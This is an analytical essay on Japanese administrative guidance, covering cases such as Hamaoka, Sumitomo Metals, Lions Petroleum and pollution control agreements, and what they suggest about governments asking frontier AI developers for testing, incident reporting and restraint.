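# Informal Administrative Guidance as a Tool for Steering Frontier AI Developers

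## What administrative guidance is

Administrative guidance (*gyosei shido* in Japanese) is a request from a government body that the recipient has no legal duty to follow. Japanese ministries have relied on it for decades with oil companies, carmakers, broadcasters and many others. In 2026 the United States began to make similar requests of the companies that build the most capable AI models. Japan's record is the longest available for judging what such requests can achieve.

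A case from 2011 shows the practice in a simple form. On 6 May, eight weeks after the Fukushima nuclear accident began, Prime Minister Naoto Kan, through his industry minister, asked the utility Chubu Electric to stop every reactor at its Hamaoka plant until it had built seawalls and other defences against an expected earthquake. Kantei's *Opening Statement by Prime Minister Naoto Kan*, the transcript from the prime minister's office, records his answer when a reporter asked about the legal basis. Kan said that no law provided for such an order: "I have simply made a request." If the company refused, he would keep trying to persuade it. Chubu's board met on Saturday without reaching a decision and agreed on Monday, as Hiroshima Peace Media's *Chubu Electric agrees to shut Hamaoka nuke plant* (2011) records, although the company expected to spend up to 250 billion yen a year on extra fuel.

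### The definition in Japanese law

The term "administrative guidance" began as bureaucratic jargon, and the press popularized it in the 1960s and 1970s, according to Nakagawa's *Administrative Guidance* (1998). It had no legal definition until Japan's Administrative Procedure Act of 1993. Article 2(6) defines it as "guidance, recommendations, advice, or other acts" by which an administrative organ asks specified persons to do something or refrain from it (*Administrative Procedure Act*, 1993, English text from Japanese Law Translation). The organ must be pursuing an administrative aim within its duties or jurisdiction, and the act must not be a "disposition".

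"Administrative organ" includes ministries, agencies, local governments and officials authorised by law to act independently. It excludes local assemblies, and a request from a parliamentary committee or party leader would not count as administrative guidance either.

The phrase about duties and jurisdiction explains why a ministry can ask for far more than it can order. Every Japanese ministry has a founding statute that lists its affairs, and separate statutes give it particular powers over private persons. *An Overview of Japanese Administrative Law* (Okitsu, 2025) gives the example of the land ministry, whose founding act lists the expropriation of land among its affairs. The ministry still cannot take anyone's land without a second statute that sets out conditions and procedures. Guidance only has to fall within the listed affairs. Japanese law requires specific authority for acts that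 impose duties or restrict rights, and guidance in theory does neither, since an owner who tears down an unlawful building on official advice has chosen to do so.

The list of affairs does set an outer limit. In February 2020 Prime Minister Shinzo Abe asked schools across the country to close because of COVID-19, and the boards of education complied. But the pandemic statute assigned such requests to prefectural governors, so Kadomatsu (2022), in *Legal countermeasures against COVID-19 in Japan*, considers the legality of Abe's request problematic.

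Guidance must also be directed at a specific recipient. Kan's request to Chubu Electric asked a particular company to do a particular thing, whereas his call for the whole nation to save electricity was an appeal. Officials may make the same request of many firms at once, and the Act calls the common content of such requests "administrative guidance guidelines".

The last condition separates guidance from a disposition (*shobun*), an official act that directly changes someone's rights or duties, such as the refusal of a licence. Someone subject to a disposition can sue to have a court revoke it. Guidance changes no rights, so it normally can't be challenged this way. A request can be guidance even if a statute mentions it. The Oil Industry Law of 1962 allowed the Ministry of International Trade and Industry to issue a "recommendation" when it found oil prices too high, and Nakagawa counts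 this as guidance because it created no duty.

Official labels can mislead, however. Whether a measure is guidance depends on the legal consequences of refusing it. Under Japan's infectious disease law, a governor "recommends" that a patient enter hospital but may hospitalize the patient by force if they decline. Since 2021, a patient who refuses also risks a fine. Kadomatsu suggests that one may read this recommendation as imposing a legal duty, contrary to the government's view.

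The Act also places some limits on how officials may give guidance. Looking back after thirty years, Nakagawa (2023) judged in *行政指導* that these provisions neither discourage nor encourage guidance, and that officials use it as they did before.

### Regulatory, conciliatory and promotional guidance

Japanese lawyers usually sort guidance by function. Regulatory guidance asks the recipient to curb or change its own conduct, as when the posts ministry in the 1970s asked broadcasters to shorten their television hours to save energy. Conciliatory guidance tries to settle a dispute between private parties, as when city officials press the builder of an apartment tower to meet the neighbours. Promotional guidance offers help, such as the agriculture ministry's technical advice to rice farmers who were moving into vegetables. Because regulatory guidance works against the recipient's interests, Kato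 Seminar's *第１０章 行政指導* (2021), a teaching text from a Japanese exam school, treats it as the hardest kind to reconcile with the principle that administration must rest on statute. Most of what governments now ask of AI companies is regulatory guidance.

In a recent case, Japan's communications ministry, MIC, issued guidance in March 2024 to LY Corporation, which operates the messaging app Line, on security and the secrecy of communications. The company reported back on 1 April, but the ministry found the remedies insufficient and asked again on 16 April. MIC's *Measures (Guidance) for Ensuring Rigorous Protection of Secrecy of Communications and Cybersecurity* (2024) lists the requests: faster work on security and on the management of contractors, a review of security governance across the group "including the parent company", and regular updates for users. The notice contains nothing about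 shareholdings. Yet Arab News (2024) reported that Naver, the South Korean firm that controlled LY's parent jointly with SoftBank, was facing a call to sell down its stake. An order to sell would have required a statutory basis. Naver's chief executive called such guidance "very unusual" and did not commit the company to following it.

The three kinds overlap. Kan's request to Chubu Electric was regulatory, but the industry minister followed it with a promise to consider financial support. Nakagawa finds this classification of little use for legal analysis and instead divides guidance by the goal the agency is pursuing. Sometimes the legislature has already adopted the goal. For example, an agency with the power to issue a corrective order may advise the firm first, and if the firm complies, both avoid the formal procedure. In other cases the agency has set the goal itself, without a mandate,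 and is making policy in the name of voluntary cooperation. This second division is more relevant to AI than the first, because where no legislature has decided what tests a model should pass before release, an official who asks for tests is also deciding the standard.

### How guidance compares with other instruments

A government that wants a firm to change its behaviour has other means, and they differ in who can enforce, see and contest them.

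| Instrument | Who can enforce it | Who can see it | Who can challenge it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Agencies and courts, with the penalties it provides | Everyone | Those whose rights it restricts, in court |
| Licence condition | The licensing agency, by penalty or by suspending the licence | Agency and licensee; the public if the agency publishes it | The licensee, by a suit to revoke it; sometimes neighbours or rivals |
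| Contract | Either party, in court | The parties, unless they publish it | The parties; outsiders rarely |
| Industry self-regulation | The industry body, by expulsion or publicity | Often everyone for the rules, but only insiders for compliance | Members, under the body's own procedures; competition authorities if it restrains trade |
| Administrative guidance | Nobody directly | Official and recipient, unless one of them publishes it | The recipient, with difficulty, since there is usually no disposition to revoke |

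In Japan's pandemic legislation, one measure moved from the bottom of this table towards the top. In 2020 a governor could request that a restaurant close and, if it stayed open, "instruct" it to. Lawyers took the instruction to create a duty, although the law set no penalty. In February 2021 the Diet, Japan's parliament, turned the instruction into an order with a fine of up to 300,000 yen. The same amendment, as Kadomatsu describes it, required governors to consult infectious disease experts first. Procedural requirements like this one are largely what officials avoid by using guidance.

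Contracts and guidance are more alike than they appear in the table, since both rest on consent. Okitsu discusses them together, noting that the state needs no special statute either to buy land for a road from a willing seller or to give advice. But the seller is bound after consenting once, while a firm that follows guidance can stop at any time. This is a serious weakness of guidance for AI, where most requests amount to asking for a promise about future conduct.

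Self-regulation and guidance often go together in Japan. Nakagawa gives the example of cable television licences. The statute required the agency to choose the best applicant, but in practice officials asked the potential applicants to agree on one of themselves, who then applied and received the licence. Upham (1996), in *Privatized Regulation*, argues that this delegation of public power to private parties was characteristic of Japanese economic regulation. He adds that neither the agency's decision to delegate nor the resulting private bargain is usually an official act that a court can review directly.

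### Why governments ask and why firms may prefer to be asked

The most obvious reason to use guidance instead of legislation is speed. Kan had Chubu's agreement in three days, sooner than any bill would have passed. Officials may also use guidance because they cannot legislate. Nakagawa describes local governments that feared having to clean up leaking waste sites at public expense. Under the prevailing view of national law, they could not impose stricter standards by local ordinance, so they could only ask operators to install better equipment or pay into a clean-up fund.

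Guidance also spares officials the work of writing a precise rule. To enforce a lockdown, Kadomatsu observes, the government would have had to define how far from home people could go and which errands were essential, and then stake its reputation on punishing violators. A request to stay at home left those judgments to the public. Guidance spares officials more work when the subject is technical, because the firm usually knows more than the ministry. An agency short of engineers can ask a company what is feasible and settle the details in conversation. Upham calls delegating regulatory decisions "cheap and safe" for officials: cheap because it relieves them of decisions that need formal procedure and expertise, and safe because few people notice. But guidance weakens accountability, because it is often unclear who is responsible for the content of the norm, and a court has little to examine.

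Firms have their own reasons to accept guidance. A request carries no penalty and may lapse when the minister changes, whereas a statute usually stays in force. A request also leaves room to bargain over the terms. Chubu Electric, for example, obtained the industry minister's assurance that it could restart Hamaoka once it had finished the safety work. A firm that follows official advice may also avoid a formal finding that it has broken the law.

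Not every firm prefers guidance to a statute. A statute also binds competitors, whereas a firm that complies alone with a costly request gives them an advantage. A statute protects directors too. Chubu appears to have examined whether its shareholders could hold it responsible for losses that followed from a request without legal basis. An order would have removed that worry.

### What governments want from frontier AI developers

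Frontier developers, or labs, are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Many of the reasons for using guidance are especially strong for labs, because the technology changes faster than legislatures act and the labs hold much of the expertise. Governments can ask labs for three main things. These differ in how much they burden the lab and how easily outsiders can verify compliance, so a request that works for one may fail for another.

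Pre-deployment testing means examining a model for dangerous capabilities or weak safeguards before release. It takes up the lab's staff time, may delay release by some weeks, and involves the discomfort of giving outsiders access to an unreleased product. Compliance is fairly easy to check because release is public and the testing body knows whether it received the model beforehand. It is harder to establish that the version tested was the version released, or that the testers had enough time and access to find important problems.

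Incident reporting means telling a government about serious failures, security breaches or harmful behaviour involving a model. Writing a report takes little effort, but it may lead to consequences such as bad publicity or lawsuits, and these are worst for the incidents that a government most needs to know about. Compliance is also hard to check, because a lab that has had no incidents and a lab that has concealed them both submit nothing. A government can tell them apart only through another source, such as an employee, an auditor or a victim.

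The third aim is restraint, which covers two different requests. Release restraint means delaying or narrowing access to a model the lab has already built. The lab forgoes revenue for a time, but it can still use the model internally and release it later. Outsiders can see whether the public has access, but not what the lab does with the model in the meantime. Capability restraint means delaying or limiting the training of more capable models. The lab risks falling behind every competitor that continues, and the gap may grow because each generation of models helps to build the next.

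Capability restraint is also the hardest of these requests to verify. A grid operator can tell whether a reactor is running, but AI training happens in data centres that run many other jobs. A lab can also improve a model through better methods or data, without any single large run for an inspector to look for. Even a real delay is weak evidence that the lab complied, because it may have been short of chips.

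Whether guidance works also depends on how many firms must comply. Kadomatsu explains that a mere request to stay at home could be enough because the aim was to reduce the total movement of people, so scattered refusals did little harm. Testing and reporting can also be useful despite some refusals, since a government that hears from most labs still learns a good deal. Capability restraint is much more easily undermined by refusals, because if one leading lab carries on training, the more capable model arrives anyway, and the labs that held back have sacrificed progress for a delay that may be very short.

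## Why firms obey requests that have no legal force

Chubu Electric shut down Hamaoka at great expense because a prime minister asked it to. Firms rarely accept such losses unless they fear what the government will do if they refuse, or hope for its help later. A government's leverage is whatever it can grant or withhold that would make refusal harmful to the firm. Two Japanese disputes, over steel in 1965 and gasoline in 1984, show where this leverage came from and how weak it could be.

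### How a request unfolds

Before making a request, officials often talk privately with firms, usually through a trade association, to learn what each firm could accept and who will object. Many of the firms have therefore helped to shape the request by the time they receive it.

At this point, a reluctant firm usually asks for a larger quota, a different base year or more time rather than refuse. An official who wants to press harder can then mention an unrelated matter on which the firm needs the government's consent. Hinting takes the official almost no effort, and a firm that has heard only a hint has little evidence to take to court.

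If the firm still refuses openly, the ministry faces a harder choice than the firm did. It can carry out the threat and risk a lawsuit, or retreat and show every other firm that refusal is safe. Not every case goes through all these stages. Chubu Electric complied within three days, and in the gasoline dispute the pressure came at almost the same time as the request.

### Sumitomo Metals against MITI, 1965

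Demand for steel fell in early 1965, and Japan's six largest producers (Yawata, Fuji, Nippon Kokan, Kawasaki, Kobe and Sumitomo Metals) discussed cutting output together. Miwa and Ramseyer (2002) reconstruct the dispute from newspapers of the time in *Capitalist Politicians, Socialist Bureaucrats?*. On 12 July the six presidents agreed to limit production from July to September to 90 per cent of its rate between the previous October and March.

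The presidents' plan was a cartel, and a private cartel exposed its members to criminal penalties without binding any of them. They therefore took it to the Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI). They reasoned that if the ministry endorsed the cuts, nobody would prosecute them and each could hold the others to their quotas. Miwa and Ramseyer think the presidents were wrong on both counts, but recent history gave the presidents some reason for confidence. Japanese law had banned cartels in principle since the Occupation, yet Ishii's *産業政策とカルテル* describes how MITI used guidance throughout the 1950s to adjust output, prices and investment.

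Sumitomo disliked its quota from the start, because a quota tied to past output hurts a growing firm most. The firm had long relied on scrap and on pig iron from other companies, but under Hosai Hyuga, its president from 1962, it was building its own blast furnaces. *The Development of Japan Steel Industry in Post-War and Entrepreneurship* (Hamada 2014) traces the expansion. The World Bank lent $33 million in 1958 towards the first furnace at the Wakayama works, and Sumitomo's share of national crude steel output rose from 5.8 per cent in 1960 to 10.1 per cent in 1965. The third Wakayama furnace, much larger than the first two, started up in April 1965, just after the base period for the quotas had ended, so its output did not count towards Sumitomo's quota.

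Hyuga argued that market shares should change with each company's efforts, and he accused Yawata and Fuji, the two largest producers, of arranging the quotas to suit themselves. Sumitomo also exported more than its rivals and wanted the quotas to cover domestic sales only. It accepted the July limits as an emergency measure, negotiated through the summer, and in November announced it would no longer cooperate. MITI told it to cut production to the level the other five companies wanted.

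On 19 November Shigeru Sahashi, MITI's vice-minister, announced that the ministry would use its legal powers to limit Sumitomo's imports of coking coal, which blast furnaces need. Japan still restricted coal imports because the governing party depended on votes from mining villages, and the powers had nothing to do with steel output. Sumitomo replied that it would sue if MITI tried to punish it.

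MITI's threat to limit Sumitomo's coal was weaker than it sounded. Sumitomo had two months' supply in reserve and planned to exceed its production quota by about 10 per cent. Miwa and Ramseyer roughly calculate that if MITI had allotted Sumitomo only enough coal for its quota, the reserve would have covered the extra production for twenty months. To exhaust the reserve in six months, MITI would have had to cut the allotment by a third. Even then, Sumitomo said, it could import pig iron, which needed no permission.

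MITI eventually allotted the firm all the coal for its quota. Miwa and Ramseyer take this as evidence that MITI never punished the firm. But the allotment included no coal for the disputed steel, so one could also read it as the mildest way of carrying out the threat.

The two sides settled in mid-January 1966. Between October and December, Sumitomo had exceeded its quota by 88,000 tons, of which it had exported 55,000. The industry disregarded the exports and deducted the other 33,000 tons from Sumitomo's next quota. By summer demand had recovered, and Sumitomo wanted the limits abolished. Its president announced in August that the company would not comply with any extension into October, and MITI ended them within days.

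Most Western scholars have nonetheless described the dispute as a victory for MITI. In Upham's 1987 book, Sumitomo's president had to visit the other steelmakers in December to promise future cooperation, and the ministry's concession was minor. The tonnage fits Miwa and Ramseyer's account better, because Sumitomo obtained the export exemption it had wanted most. But Sumitomo also stayed in the cartel and gave back 33,000 tons, so it did not win as completely as they describe.

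### Lions Petroleum and the cancelled loan, 1984–85

Nineteen years later MITI stopped a far smaller company. Taiji Sato ran Lions Petroleum (also called Lions Oil), a discount gasoline chain with eight filling stations and 45 franchises. He had started with one badly placed station in Tokyo, charging 20 per cent less than its competitors. In November 1984 he signed a contract to import gasoline from the Singapore Petroleum Company. TIME's *Up Against a Miti Fortress* puts the cargo at 18,860 barrels, or about 3,000 kilolitres.

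No statute forbade the import. The Oil Industry Law of 1962 required only that importers notify MITI, according to a later appeal ruling on the Courts of Japan website. But the ministry had used guidance to keep out all gasoline, kerosene and diesel oil. Its main argument was that refining yields these products together in roughly fixed proportions, so if gasoline imports grew, refiners would process less crude and the country might run short of the other fuels.

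Sato gave his account in Reason's *The Lion That Roared*. While a tanker was on its way to Osaka, the MITI minister, Keijiro Murata, advised him to give up the import and asked Sato's bank not to lend him the money. The bank cancelled its loan commitment, and Sato abandoned the plan. He then tried the Singapore refiner again, then the national oil companies of the Philippines and China, but each deal fell through. He said the Philippine ambassador asked him to cancel the contract and hinted that it might endanger talks on a $600 million Japanese loan.

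The claims about the bank and the ambassador rest on Sato's word. He was not a neutral witness, because he had lost $1 million and written a book about his fight. The import ban is not in doubt, since the appeal judges described it in detail.

If Sato's account is right, MITI had no permit to withhold from Lions, so it went to others who needed the government's favour. A firm that needs nothing from a ministry may still depend on a lender or supplier that needs the ministry's favour.

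In January 1986 a statute replaced the informal ban. It allowed gasoline imports, but only by companies that could adjust refining yields, store the fuel and correct its quality, which in practice meant refiners. The appeal judges attributed the change to foreign demands that Japan open its market. They accepted that the conditions made entry extremely difficult for anyone not already refining oil, but upheld the statute.

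### Where the leverage came from

In the 1950s Japanese manufacturers needed government consent to obtain foreign currency for imports, and most depended on imported materials. The political scientist Chalmers Johnson called the foreign exchange law "the single most important instrument" of guidance that MITI ever had. Miwa and Ramseyer quote Johnson but disagree with him. They found no case before the steel dispute in which the ministry had even threatened to use this law to enforce an unrelated request.

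Officials have much less to bargain with when a formula decides who gets a quota. Cotton spinning is a good example. MITI had to divide the foreign currency for raw cotton by a formula, according to the number of spindles each mill had registered. Earlier scholars had written, wrongly, that it gave the currency only to cooperative mills. Mills with unregistered spindles bought their cotton on a resale market, and by 1961 they produced nearly 15 per cent of the industry's output.

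Control over credit gave the government strong influence over some firms but little over others. The state-owned Japan Development Bank offered cheap loans, and according to a US government guide for American businessmen, MITI's support helped firms get these loans and borrow from commercial banks. But over a third of the bank's lending in the 1960s went to ocean shipping, and borrowers had to accept government controls. One shipping line, Sanko Steamship, announced in the mid-1950s that it would take no more government loans, and raised money privately. Its market value grew from 3.6 billion yen in 1964 to 514 billion in 1973, the fastest growth in the industry.

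Miwa and Ramseyer also deny that MITI could ration private loans, because banks lent at market rates and had no queue of borrowers for officials to manage. Their argument is persuasive for large companies with a choice of lenders, but a small importer with a cargo at sea and a single loan commitment was much more vulnerable to official pressure.

A firm may hesitate to offend a ministry that subsidizes it, even if the subsidy does not change its investment decisions. A company that receives money to build ships can move its own funds to another purpose, so the subsidy may enrich it without changing what it builds.

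Publicity can hurt either the ministry or the firm. Sahashi made his coal threat in public, and Upham writes that Sumitomo's refusal made it a "pariah" among the steelmakers. But Sumitomo answered in the same newspapers, which covered at length its view that MITI had no right to order production cuts. A ministry whose legal authority is doubtful may do better to keep its request quiet.

Established firms also expect to deal with the same officials for decades over plant sites, permits, taxes and other matters. The economists George Eads and Kozo Yamamura wrote that uncooperative firms could expect "indirect retribution from a disappointed or displeased ministry", either at once or later. Officials need not decide in advance which application they will delay. The prospect of retribution matters less to a newcomer such as Sato, who had few past favours to protect and kept looking for suppliers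 after his first defeat. Firms can also have leverage over officials, since Sato alleged that senior MITI officials hoped for jobs in the oil companies after they retired.

### What MITI lost when controls ended

Sahashi probably threatened Sumitomo's coal because MITI controlled little else that a steelmaker needed from abroad. Steelmakers could already import iron ore freely. Japan had begun to open its economy in 1959, and Miwa and Ramseyer cite figures showing that 44 per cent of imports by volume were free of restrictions in 1960 and 92 per cent in 1963. In 1964, according to Kobe Steel's company history, Japan accepted the obligations of Article 8 of the International Monetary Fund's agreement, which limits controls on payments for trade, and joined the OECD, the group of industrial economies.

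The ministry was no more successful with the oil refiner Idemitsu, which refused to follow its industry's production limits. In January 1966 the refiners' trade association asked MITI to make Idemitsu comply. The ministry pleaded and negotiated but never threatened to punish the company. By September the ministry had dropped the limits, and Idemitsu rejoined the association.

MITI still had considerable formal power over refiners at the time, including the power to refuse applications for new refineries. But when members of the Diet asked in 1962 whether MITI would use its control over refining capacity for other ends, a bureau chief had said that this would be undesirable. A licensing power gives officials leverage only if firms believe the officials are willing to misuse it.

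Controls lasted longer in oil than in most industries. MITI gave up its gasoline quotas in 1988 and, in 1992, its guidance on how much crude refiners should process, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Japan's Deregulation Under Threat*. Oil & Gas Journal's *Japan's Refiner/Marketers Continue To Grapple With Downstream Deregulation* reports that the retail price of gasoline collapsed when the government later declined to renew the 1986 import law. The fall suggests that refiners had gained a good deal from the import limits.

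Officials who use another policy as leverage over firms lose that leverage when the policy ends. This also matters for the leverage the US government showed against AI labs in June 2026.

### A simple condition for compliance

A short inequality captures most of what happened in these disputes. A firm complies when

C < p × R + G

Here C is the cost of complying and R is what retaliation would cost the firm. The probability of retaliation, p, is the firm's estimate, which may differ from what officials intend. G is the value of the future goodwill the firm earns by complying.

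Suppose complying with a request would cost a firm 40, retaliation for refusing would cost it 60, and the goodwill earned by complying is worth 15. If the firm puts the probability of retaliation at 0.5, the expected cost of refusing is 0.5 × 60 + 15 = 45, so it complies. At a probability of 0.3, the expected cost is only 33, so it refuses. The threshold is (40 − 15) / 60, or about 0.42. A ministry can therefore lose a firm's cooperation without losing any legal power, because the firm has come to doubt that officials will retaliate.

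When the ministry loses a control, R falls instead. If the worst it can do now costs the firm 45 rather than 60, the right-hand side is 37.5 at a probability of 0.5, and the firm refuses again.

Sumitomo's promise to sue made retaliation less likely, and its coal reserve made retaliation less painful. MITI then reduced the cost of complying by leaving exports out of the quota. If such a concession lowers C from 40 to 30, the firm complies even at a probability of 0.3, because 33 is more than 30. But a ministry that retreats once lowers every firm's estimate of p in the next dispute, and Sumitomo defied the cartel again within the year.

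The condition fits Lions Petroleum less well. Sato had no chance to weigh a possible penalty against the profit on the gasoline, because he could not buy it once the bank had withdrawn.

It also treats C, the cost of complying, as fixed, but that cost often depends on what competitors do. When five steelmakers hold back production, the price stays up and the sixth gains more by selling freely, so complying becomes more expensive as more firms comply. A request that all leading AI labs slow their training could have the same problem.

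### Three explanations of compliance

Scholars disagree about which part of the inequality mattered most in Japan. In *MITI and the Japanese Miracle* (1982), Johnson described a "developmental state" whose officials planned economic growth and had strong means of making firms follow their plans. On this view, p × R was large, and firms complied because they had good reason to fear the ministry. Johnson therefore counted the steel dispute as a win for MITI, though he noted that Sumitomo's export quota went up.

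In a 1986 essay, the legal scholar John Haley argued that MITI relied on guidance because it often had no formal power to use instead. A ministry in that position has to bargain, lowering C or raising G in the inequality until the firm agrees. Haley concluded that Sumitomo had forced MITI to withdraw the coal threat and increase the company's share of production.

Miwa and Ramseyer go further and argue that MITI never had an industrial policy to impose. Voters had elected a pro-business party, and its politicians gave officials neither the subsidies nor the penalties they would have needed to direct investment. Firms followed guidance when it suited them. In steel, the companies had designed the cuts themselves and wanted the ministry to enforce them, so for most of them C was close to zero or even negative. Miwa and Ramseyer add that Japanese Marxist academics believed the ministry's boasts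 and Western scholars then repeated the academics' account. Their evidence for this claim is much weaker than their evidence on the steel dispute.

Counting punishments will not settle the disagreement, because if a threat is credible enough, every firm complies and the ministry never has to carry it out. A very powerful ministry may therefore punish no more firms than a powerless one. MITI had apparently never used its foreign exchange powers against a disobedient firm before 1965, but this proves less than Miwa and Ramseyer suggest.

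Knowing who first proposed each measure would help more, and ministry files and trade association minutes might show this. The gap between the first request and the final terms is also informative, because it should be much larger if the ministry bargained than if it commanded. Refusals should become more common after a control disappears if firms had complied out of fear, but should change little if firms were doing what they wanted anyway.

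Sumitomo and Idemitsu refused soon after Japan lifted controls on most imports, as we would expect if firms obey out of fear. But two refusals are weak evidence, and the steel slump had also made production cuts unusually painful for Sumitomo, which had new furnaces to pay for.

If MITI retaliated in the years after 1965 against Sumitomo for its refusal, it did so too mildly to stop the expansion that had caused the dispute. Sumitomo started up a fourth furnace at Wakayama in 1967 and the first at its new Kashima works in 1971. According to Hamada's figures, its share of crude steel rose from 10.1 per cent in 1965 to 12.0 per cent in 1970. It might have grown faster with the ministry's favour.

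Different explanations may also apply to different recipients of the same request. Five steelmakers wanted the production cuts, and MITI had to bargain with the sixth. Refiners had little reason to resent a ban that kept out cheaper gasoline, whereas Sato, by his own account, gave in only after he lost his loan. A simple compliance rate would count the willing steelmakers and refiners as successes for the ministry, and statistical studies of what guidance achieved have the same problem.

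The most useful cases for judging the power of guidance are those in which a firm complied at real expense and did not stand to gain from a cartel. Chubu Electric's shutdown of its Hamaoka nuclear plant seems to be one, but even there the motives are hard to separate, because the company depended on the government's goodwill for the future of its reactors.

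## What guidance achieved in Japanese industry and where it failed

Japanese factories in the 1960s and 1970s paid for cleaner fuel and new equipment because their mayors asked them to, in some cases before the mayors had any legal power over pollution. The factories got no cartel in return, so pollution control is better evidence of what guidance can do than the steel and gasoline disputes. In the same years, MITI tried to reorganize the car industry and largely failed. For two decades, banks closely followed the Bank of Japan's requests to limit their lending, but economists still disagree about how much difference this made.

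### Pollution control agreements

A pollution control agreement is a firm's written promise to a local government to limit its pollution, usually by more than national law requires. The oldest was made in Shimane prefecture in 1952, according to *Ecological modernization in Japan* (Elliott and Okubo, 2016). Yokohama's December 1964 agreement with the Electric Power Development Company became the model for later ones. The company wanted to build a coal-fired power station on land the city had reclaimed from the sea.

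Yokohama's mayor, Ichio Asukata, was a Socialist who had recently won office amid anger about dirty air. He had no authority over the plant, because MITI regulated emissions from power stations. But the city had sold the land to another utility, Tokyo Electric, under a contract that required the city's approval for any resale. According to *Local Approaches to Environmental Compliance* (Bianchi, Cruz and Nakamura, 2005), the buyer agreed, in exchange for Asukata's approval, to burn domestic coal containing about 0.3 per cent sulphur. This meant roughly 250 parts per million of sulphur oxides in the flue gas, when the national standard allowed 2,200. The buyer also agreed to adopt the best available technology, generate less power when the air was bad, and admit city inspectors, who had no legal right to enter.

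The city prepared to check such promises. By 1966 it had a network of instruments that sent air quality readings over telephone lines, and it set up a pollution research institute with 35 staff. Asukata, a lawyer, maintained that the agreements were private contracts and could include penalties, but Elliott and Okubo write that they were not legally enforceable. According to Bianchi and colleagues, companies kept to them because an agreement ended the protests and implied that the city approved of the plant.

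Sulphur dioxide in Yokohama's air began to fall in 1966. In 1970 the large factories in one industrial area emitted 60 tons of sulphur oxides a day, compared with the 300 tons forecast in 1966. Since the 300 tons was only a forecast, this does not show that emissions fell by four-fifths. The method worked only on large firms that wanted to build or expand. The city had little to offer a plant with no such plans, and it could not negotiate with large numbers of small workshops, so it issued guidelines for them instead.

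Kitakyushu, a steel city in the south-west, brought existing plants under agreement. In 1970 the city and its prefecture formed a committee with the thirty factories that emitted 97 per cent of the city's sulphur oxides, and in 1972 fifty-four factories signed agreements. An annex to each agreement set out the factory's fuels, their sulphur content and the measures it would take, and the factory had to consult the city before changing its plan. Officials used years of monitoring and a wind tunnel experiment to calculate each factory's share of the pollution. One company paid for its own wind tunnel test and got the same result. Unlike Yokohama, which published its agreements in full, Kitakyushu kept the annexes confidential because they contained trade secrets, and firms seem to have disclosed more as a result.

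Compliance could be very expensive. One Kitakyushu factory switched to low-sulphur oil even though it had calculated that doing so would take half its profits. From 1976 every monitoring station in the city met the national standard for sulphur dioxide, which the government had made about three times stricter in 1973.

The agreements were only partly responsible for this. A national law of 1968 had given cities authority over emissions, so a firm that refused to sign in 1972 could expect regulation. The oil shocks of 1973 and 1979 also gave factories a reason to burn less fuel. At the Yahata steelworks, Kitakyushu's largest plant, sulphur oxide emissions in 1990 were about 2 per cent of their 1970 level. Low-sulphur fuel and materials accounted for 42 per cent of the reduction, and equipment that removed sulphur from flue gas accounted for 25 per cent. The remaining third came from energy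 saving and recycling, much of which the steelworks would probably have done without the agreement.

Osaka refused to use agreements. Its officials feared that a firm would treat a signed limit as permission to ignore better technology later, so they relied on plain administrative guidance, giving each factory a reduction target and asking for a plan to meet it. In Nishiyodogawa, a ward where small factories stood among houses, the city inspected 230 factories and estimated how much each contributed to the pollution. Between 1969 and 1972 the concentration of sulphur dioxide there fell from 0.083 to 0.042 parts per million, below the target of 0.05. Osaka also made compliance cheaper by offering low-interest loans and offering to buy the sites of small factories that moved away. It had bought 72 sites by 1991.

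Requests achieved much less in Yokkaichi, home to the largest petrochemical complex in Asia. Local officials suggested remedies from the early 1960s, but the factories took no effective action, even as asthma spread through the neighbourhood. They did follow a government committee's advice to build smokestacks 100 to 200 metres high, which was cheaper than removing the sulphur. The polluted area then grew from 20 per cent of the city in 1965 to more than half in 1971. Nine patients sued six of the companies in 1967 and won in 1972. The prefecture imposed binding limits on total emissions, and emissions fell from over 100,000 tons in 1971 to 17,000 in 1975.

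Japanese local governments eventually had more than 30,000 pollution control agreements in effect. Matsuno (2007), in *Pollution control agreements in Japan*, sent out two questionnaires about them and concluded that they had largely controlled traditional industrial pollution. Earlier case studies had found that the agreements reduced sulphur oxides more than any other policy instrument did.

Elliott and Okubo got a less favourable result from national statistics. They tested whether large firms spent more on pollution control in years when more agreements were signed, allowing for the business cycle, interest rates and a 1993 environmental law. The estimated effect on spending per firm was half its standard error, so the true effect could easily be zero. But they had just 21 annual observations, and they counted a trivial promise the same as a demanding one. Signings in manufacturing also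 peaked around 1990, long after the main fall in sulphur. The city cases are better evidence on this point because they connect particular promises to particular fuels and chimneys, although they can't separate the agreements' effects from those of other changes at the time.

### The attempt to consolidate the car makers

In 1961 MITI was preparing to open the Japanese car market to imports, which it hoped to do by the spring of 1963. It feared that Japan's car makers were too many and too small to compete with foreign ones. Toyota's *Motorization and Liberalization of Trade and Capital* describes MITI's plan to sort them into three groups of two or three companies each, for mass-produced cars, sports and luxury cars, and minicars.

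MITI also wanted a statute covering the three industries it considered weakest against foreign competition, which Honda's *Launching the S360 and T360* lists as passenger cars, special steel and petrochemicals. The government submitted a special measures bill to the Diet in 1963, but it never became law. For cars, the bill was meant to consolidate the existing makers and restrict new entrants.

Honda was then a successful motorcycle company that had never sold a car. It developed vehicles quickly, showed two small sports cars and a mini-truck at the Tokyo motor show in October 1962, and entered the car market the following year. Honda calls itself the last Japanese company to enter it. Some consolidation followed, most notably when Nissan absorbed a smaller rival, Prince, in 1966. But the industry never consolidated into the three groups MITI wanted, and Honda grew into one of the largest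 car makers in the world.

These accounts come from companies that did well after the plan failed, and they may exaggerate the ministry's opposition. Still, the car makers had too much to lose for guidance alone to be enough. A Kitakyushu factory lost part of its profits by using cleaner oil, whereas a car maker would have lost its independence in a merger, and Honda would have lost the whole market by staying out. A promise of future goodwill was unlikely to make up for that. The proposed restriction may even have encouraged Honda to hurry, because a firm that expects officials to close a market has a strong reason to enter first.

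### Window guidance and the supply of credit

The Bank of Japan, the central bank, tried to control credit by setting quarterly ceilings on how much banks could increase their lending. Banks had no legal duty to follow this "window guidance". At first it applied mainly to the city banks, the large commercial banks that lent to big companies. In 1973 the Bank of Japan extended it to almost all the institutions it dealt with, including the larger foreign banks. It applied the ceilings strictly when it was fighting inflation, but at other times it often accepted the banks' own lending plans.

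Banks had strong reasons to comply. The central bank lent to them below the market rate and decided how much each could borrow, and the finance ministry decided where they could open branches. *Japan's Monetary Policy Transition, 1955-2005* (Rhodes and Yoshino, 2007) found that in the 1960s the city banks' lending stayed within one per cent of the target in every quarter but one. Rhodes and Yoshino (1999) found that compliance remained high for about two decades and weakened in the final years.

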